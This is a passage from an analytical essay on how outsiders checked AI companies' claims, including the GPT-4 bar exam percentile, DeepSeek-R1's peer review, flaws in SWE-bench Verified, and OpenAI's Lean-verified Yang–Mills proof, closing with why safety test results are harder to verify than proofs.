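The essays were a bigger problem. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam, but the essay marks had not come from the official grading process, so the total of 298 was uncertain. Even if the marks were accurate, about 85% of the people who passed scored higher on the essays than GPT-4. This matters because lawyers spend much more of their time writing than answering multiple-choice questions.

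Martínez had to estimate some of these percentiles from summary statistics, so they are approximate. The right comparison group also depends on the question. The score alone is enough to tell whether the model could pass, but someone thinking of replacing a lawyer with it should compare it with people who passed. It is hard to think of a question for which February candidates are the best comparison, and OpenAI's abstract mentioned only "test takers", without indicating that the group mattered.

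He could do all of this without OpenAI's help because exam authorities publish their statistics and anyone could pay to use GPT-4. But he had no way to make the company respond, and the abstract of its report still has the top-10% claim. Models have improved enormously since both GPT-4 cases, so these percentiles don't show what a current model can do in a law office. It is still easy to choose a flattering comparison group by mistake, and outsiders can easily catch this if the company names the group.

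### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a preprint on how it had trained the model. The preprint's main claim was that a language model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and did not give it worked examples of human reasoning to copy. The company then submitted the paper to *Nature*, which published it on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a republished *Nature* news story, describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

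Eight referees examined the paper. They could read the manuscript, question the authors and try the model themselves, because DeepSeek had made it publicly available to download. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and how it had tested the model's safety. It also answered a question about contamination by describing how it had tried to keep test questions out of the training data, and it added results from tests released after the model.

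The referees also raised the suspicion, which the preprint could not settle, that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. Press reports in January had suggested that people at OpenAI thought so. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the underlying model had learned from the web, which contains plenty of AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, told the magazine that he could not be completely sure, but other laboratories had got good results with the same recipe, which persuaded him that DeepSeek probably had no need to copy. Replication did more to address the suspicion than the referees' correspondence with DeepSeek, because referees cannot inspect training data that a company keeps private.

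The published version disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost the equivalent of $294,000. That was on top of the about $6 million DeepSeek had already spent on the base model from which it made R1. Even after peer review, the line under Scientific American's headline left out the base model's cost and said DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000", roughly a twentieth of the combined figure.

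*Nature* used the occasion to publish an editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), urging other companies to follow. It argued that independent expert review counters hype, since companies can choose the benchmarks that suit them, and that unverified claims about such widely used technology are a risk to society. It cited Med-PaLM, a medical model that Google described in *Nature* in 2023 but kept closed, as an example for companies worried about their secrets. *Nature* has an obvious interest in this argument because it wants companies to submit papers, but the changes to the R1 paper are decent evidence for it.

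A later critic thought the referees had been too lenient. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* gives the background to a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The critic read the paper and its 83 pages of supplementary material and found that the main text described the training data only as coming from the internet. The supplement counted the mathematics problems and the code but did not explain where they came from, how DeepSeek had collected them, or whether they raised copyright problems. The safety tests used fixed sets of prompts, whereas a real attacker will change tactics until something works. The paper also did not discuss who is responsible if the model produces something harmful.

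The complaint about data is the strongest, and Gallifant's group had made nearly the same one about GPT-4. *Nature* had more power over its authors than that group had over OpenAI, but did not use that power to get the data published. The point about attackers is also fair. Legal responsibility is a question for legislators, and a paper on reinforcement learning doesn't need to cover it.

### Whether peer review is too slow

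Ordinary journal review is too slow to decide whether a model should be released. R1 had been public for eight months when the reviewed paper appeared. By then, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times, and DeepSeek had released an upgraded R1 and then a newer model, V3.1. If the referees had found that R1 was dangerous, nobody could have recalled it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

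Peer review is fast enough for findings that outlast the model. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Those researchers benefited from a more accurate account of the method even after the model was out of date. The preprint was already available, so the review did not delay them.

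Companies reuse many of their safety tests from one model to the next, often for a year or more, so they could send the tests to referees instead of the system card. Referees would have months to ask whether the questions measure the danger, how much elicitation is enough, and what score should cause alarm. A launch-day card could then report a new result on a reviewed test. Referees would still not see whether staff had run the test properly on a given model, but they could have caught problems like the overly easy format of OpenAI's virology test before OpenAI ran it on several models.

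### SWE-bench Verified

A test can also stop working after it passes peer review. SWE-bench is a coding test that gives a model the description of a real problem in open-source software and asks it to change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests, usually ones the software's developers added with the original fix, then determine whether the change works. Researchers, mostly at Princeton, built SWE-bench from 2,294 such problems and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed conference.

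OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its safety framework, but found that many of the tasks were unfair. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. Some descriptions were too vague to act on, and some hidden tests would reject a correct answer. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. The standard was strict, since one developer's serious objection was enough to remove a task, but that is still a high share for a test that had passed peer review. In August 2024, OpenAI and the original researchers released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

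Scores on the new test became some of the most quoted numbers in the industry, and companies put them in launch announcements and system cards. GPT-4o initially scored about 33%. By the end of 2025 the best published score was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faulty tests or descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution using any other name would fail.

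Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the test. Their flaws had been there from the beginning, but they hardly mattered when the best model scored 33%, because most of its failures were on other tasks. A model that scores 80% fails 100 tasks, and up to 82 of those failures could be due to the flaws. If none of the faulty tasks could be passed honestly, no honest score could exceed 83.6%.

OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix, or details of it, for some tasks, which suggests that they had seen the answers in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, a reader could not tell whether 80% was too high or too low.

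This was largely an audit by an insider, and OpenAI had some interest in the outcome because its own best score was slightly below Anthropic's record. But the tasks and OpenAI's reasoning about individual examples were public, so anyone could check whether it was right about them. Outsiders had also warned about the test eight months before OpenAI gave it up. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the description of a problem and asked which file contained the fault. Accuracy reached 76% on the benchmark, but no more than 53% on software outside it. OpenAI abandoned the checked version 18 months after its release. It deserves credit for publicly discarding a measure it had helped to create, but scores from that period remain in old system cards, mostly without a warning.

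### The proof on Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The proof covers "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, and it had worked very well for half a century without such a proof. The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The other half, the mass gap, concerns the lowest possible mass of the theory's particles and was still open in late November.

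OpenAI had the proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the manuscripts behind this and two other discoveries "raw research data", and said the company had asked outside experts to act as shepherds and organise groups to understand them.

For Yang–Mills, the shepherds were five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. They were about as well qualified as a review panel can be. Arthur Jaffe had written the prize problem's official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with the physicist Edward Witten. Earlier that year, Michael Douglas had formalized a simpler theory in Lean with Hoback and other colleagues, in *Formalization of QFT* (2026).

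The committee barely had to check whether the steps of the proof were valid, because the computer had verified them. Its job was to establish what the proof proved. In the committee's second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described checking that the definitions in the Lean file matched the ones that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

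A computer-checked proof can still mislead if the theorem it proves is not the one announced. Suppose someone announces a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2, but the theorem in the file says that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246. The computer will accept the proof, and the theorem is true and impressive, but it is weaker than the announced one. A similar problem can arise in physics. Douglas's earlier project had proved in Lean that a "free" theory, in which particles never affect one another, satisfies a standard list of requirements for a quantum field theory. A theorem stating only that some theory meets those requirements would therefore fall far short of establishing Yang–Mills theory.

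In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues on the committee reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as evidence was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, so the claim OpenAI had announced was right. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier human work on which the construction rests.

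The committee's handling of the material was controversial. For two weeks after the announcement, outsiders knew about the proof but could not see it. On 5 November, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that mathematicians were pressing for its release, and that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week but not yet the 1,147 pages of the written proof. The Lean version went online on 10 November, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026). Until then, outsiders could not check the proof and had to take the word of OpenAI and five eminent people, much as they would with a system card.

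Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay so that readers would get the material along with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compared this to the few days that arXiv's moderators hold a new paper. Given the weak theorem and the missing credit, the argument is reasonable. But they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set it, and that physicists had never discussed it openly. They therefore stopped delaying and released everything else they had, marked as unassessed, along with the problems they already knew about. The committee still had much to read, because the Yang–Mills theorem is only one part of a larger result on the strong force and the Standard Model of particle physics, as KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* notes.

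### Errors that review caught and missed

| Case | What the examiners could see | Main problems they found | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report | The published documents | Missing details on data, raters and uncertainty | 10 months |
| Bar exam score | Public exam statistics and the released model | A flattering comparison group | 2 months to a draft, 12 to a journal |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The paper, the authors' answers and the model itself | Missing details on data and safety, and overly human language | 8 months |
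| SWE-bench Verified | All the tasks and many attempts at them | Faulty tests and memorised answers | 18 months |
| Yang–Mills proof | The complete formal proof | A theorem that was too weak, and missing credit | 30 days |

Examiners were good at noticing omissions, overstatements, and mismatches between a result and the sentence announcing it. The bar exam percentile and the first Yang–Mills theorem were both real results, but they did not establish what a reader would naturally take the announcements to mean. Neither a computer nor the company's own staff had corrected this before the announcement. It took someone who knew bar exams in one case and quantum field theory in the other.

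Outsiders were much worse at checking anything that depended on records the company kept, and more reviewers would not have helped. Twelve reviewers could not find out what was in GPT-4's training data, and eight *Nature* referees could not confirm what was in DeepSeek's.

Companies also responded more when they wanted something from the examiners. DeepSeek wanted to publish in *Nature*, so it answered the referees and added to its paper. OpenAI had asked the Yang–Mills committee to examine its proof, so the verdict would have been hard to ignore. Martínez had no leverage over OpenAI, and the company did not change its abstract, even though his correction was the clearest of the five.

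Outsiders examined the hardest material fastest, partly because the computer had already done the most laborious part and partly because the company handed over the complete argument. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and from what is already proved. In Goldman's terms, Lean is therefore vastly more likely to accept a valid proof than an invalid one, and the ratio does not depend on the submitter's honesty. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* made the same point about an earlier OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

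OpenAI's record is weaker for proofs without computer verification. In February 2026 it published attempts, written in ordinary mathematical prose, at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. By the autumn, according to The Next Web, putting the fluid-flow proof into Lean and verifying it took a further 17 hours. Readers have little reason to accept a proof without this kind of check when a company can make one checkable in less than a day.

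Even a perfect check in Lean cannot establish who deserves credit for a result. Nor could it settle a dispute over the fluid-flow result, because the evidence about people's conduct is in emails and memories. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using. Scientific American reports both the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

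A safety claim is much harder to check than a proof, because a safety test covers only the cases that somebody tried, while a proof can cover infinitely many. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls below 5% only when p is above about 0.3%, so the testers cannot confidently rule out a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in every million similar attempts. Even this estimate assumes that real attempts resemble the tests, but attackers look for prompts that nobody tested and have more time to search than the testers did.

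Accepting the Yang–Mills result means trusting the Lean software, which many people have examined, and the match between the theorem and the announcement, which anyone who knows enough physics can now examine. To accept that a model is below a danger threshold, a reader has to trust that the testers chose the right tests, tried hard enough, reported the bad results and set the threshold sensibly. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof, but experts do not yet agree on which scores would make a model safe. Five of the best-qualified people in the world needed a month to establish that a proved theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, so a few days is not long to establish that a set of test scores supports a system card's conclusions.

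These five cases do not give an error rate for company reports. Five would be too few even if drawn at random, and these are well known largely because an examination turned up something interesting. A claim that an outsider checks and finds correct seldom gets a paper. The cases are also mostly about capabilities and mathematics, and in none of them did an outsider confirm that a frontier model was safe. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to list all the claims in a year's system cards, pick perhaps 100 at random, and try to check each one. They should separately report how many claims they could not check, since that group might well be larger than either the claims found correct or the claims found wrong.
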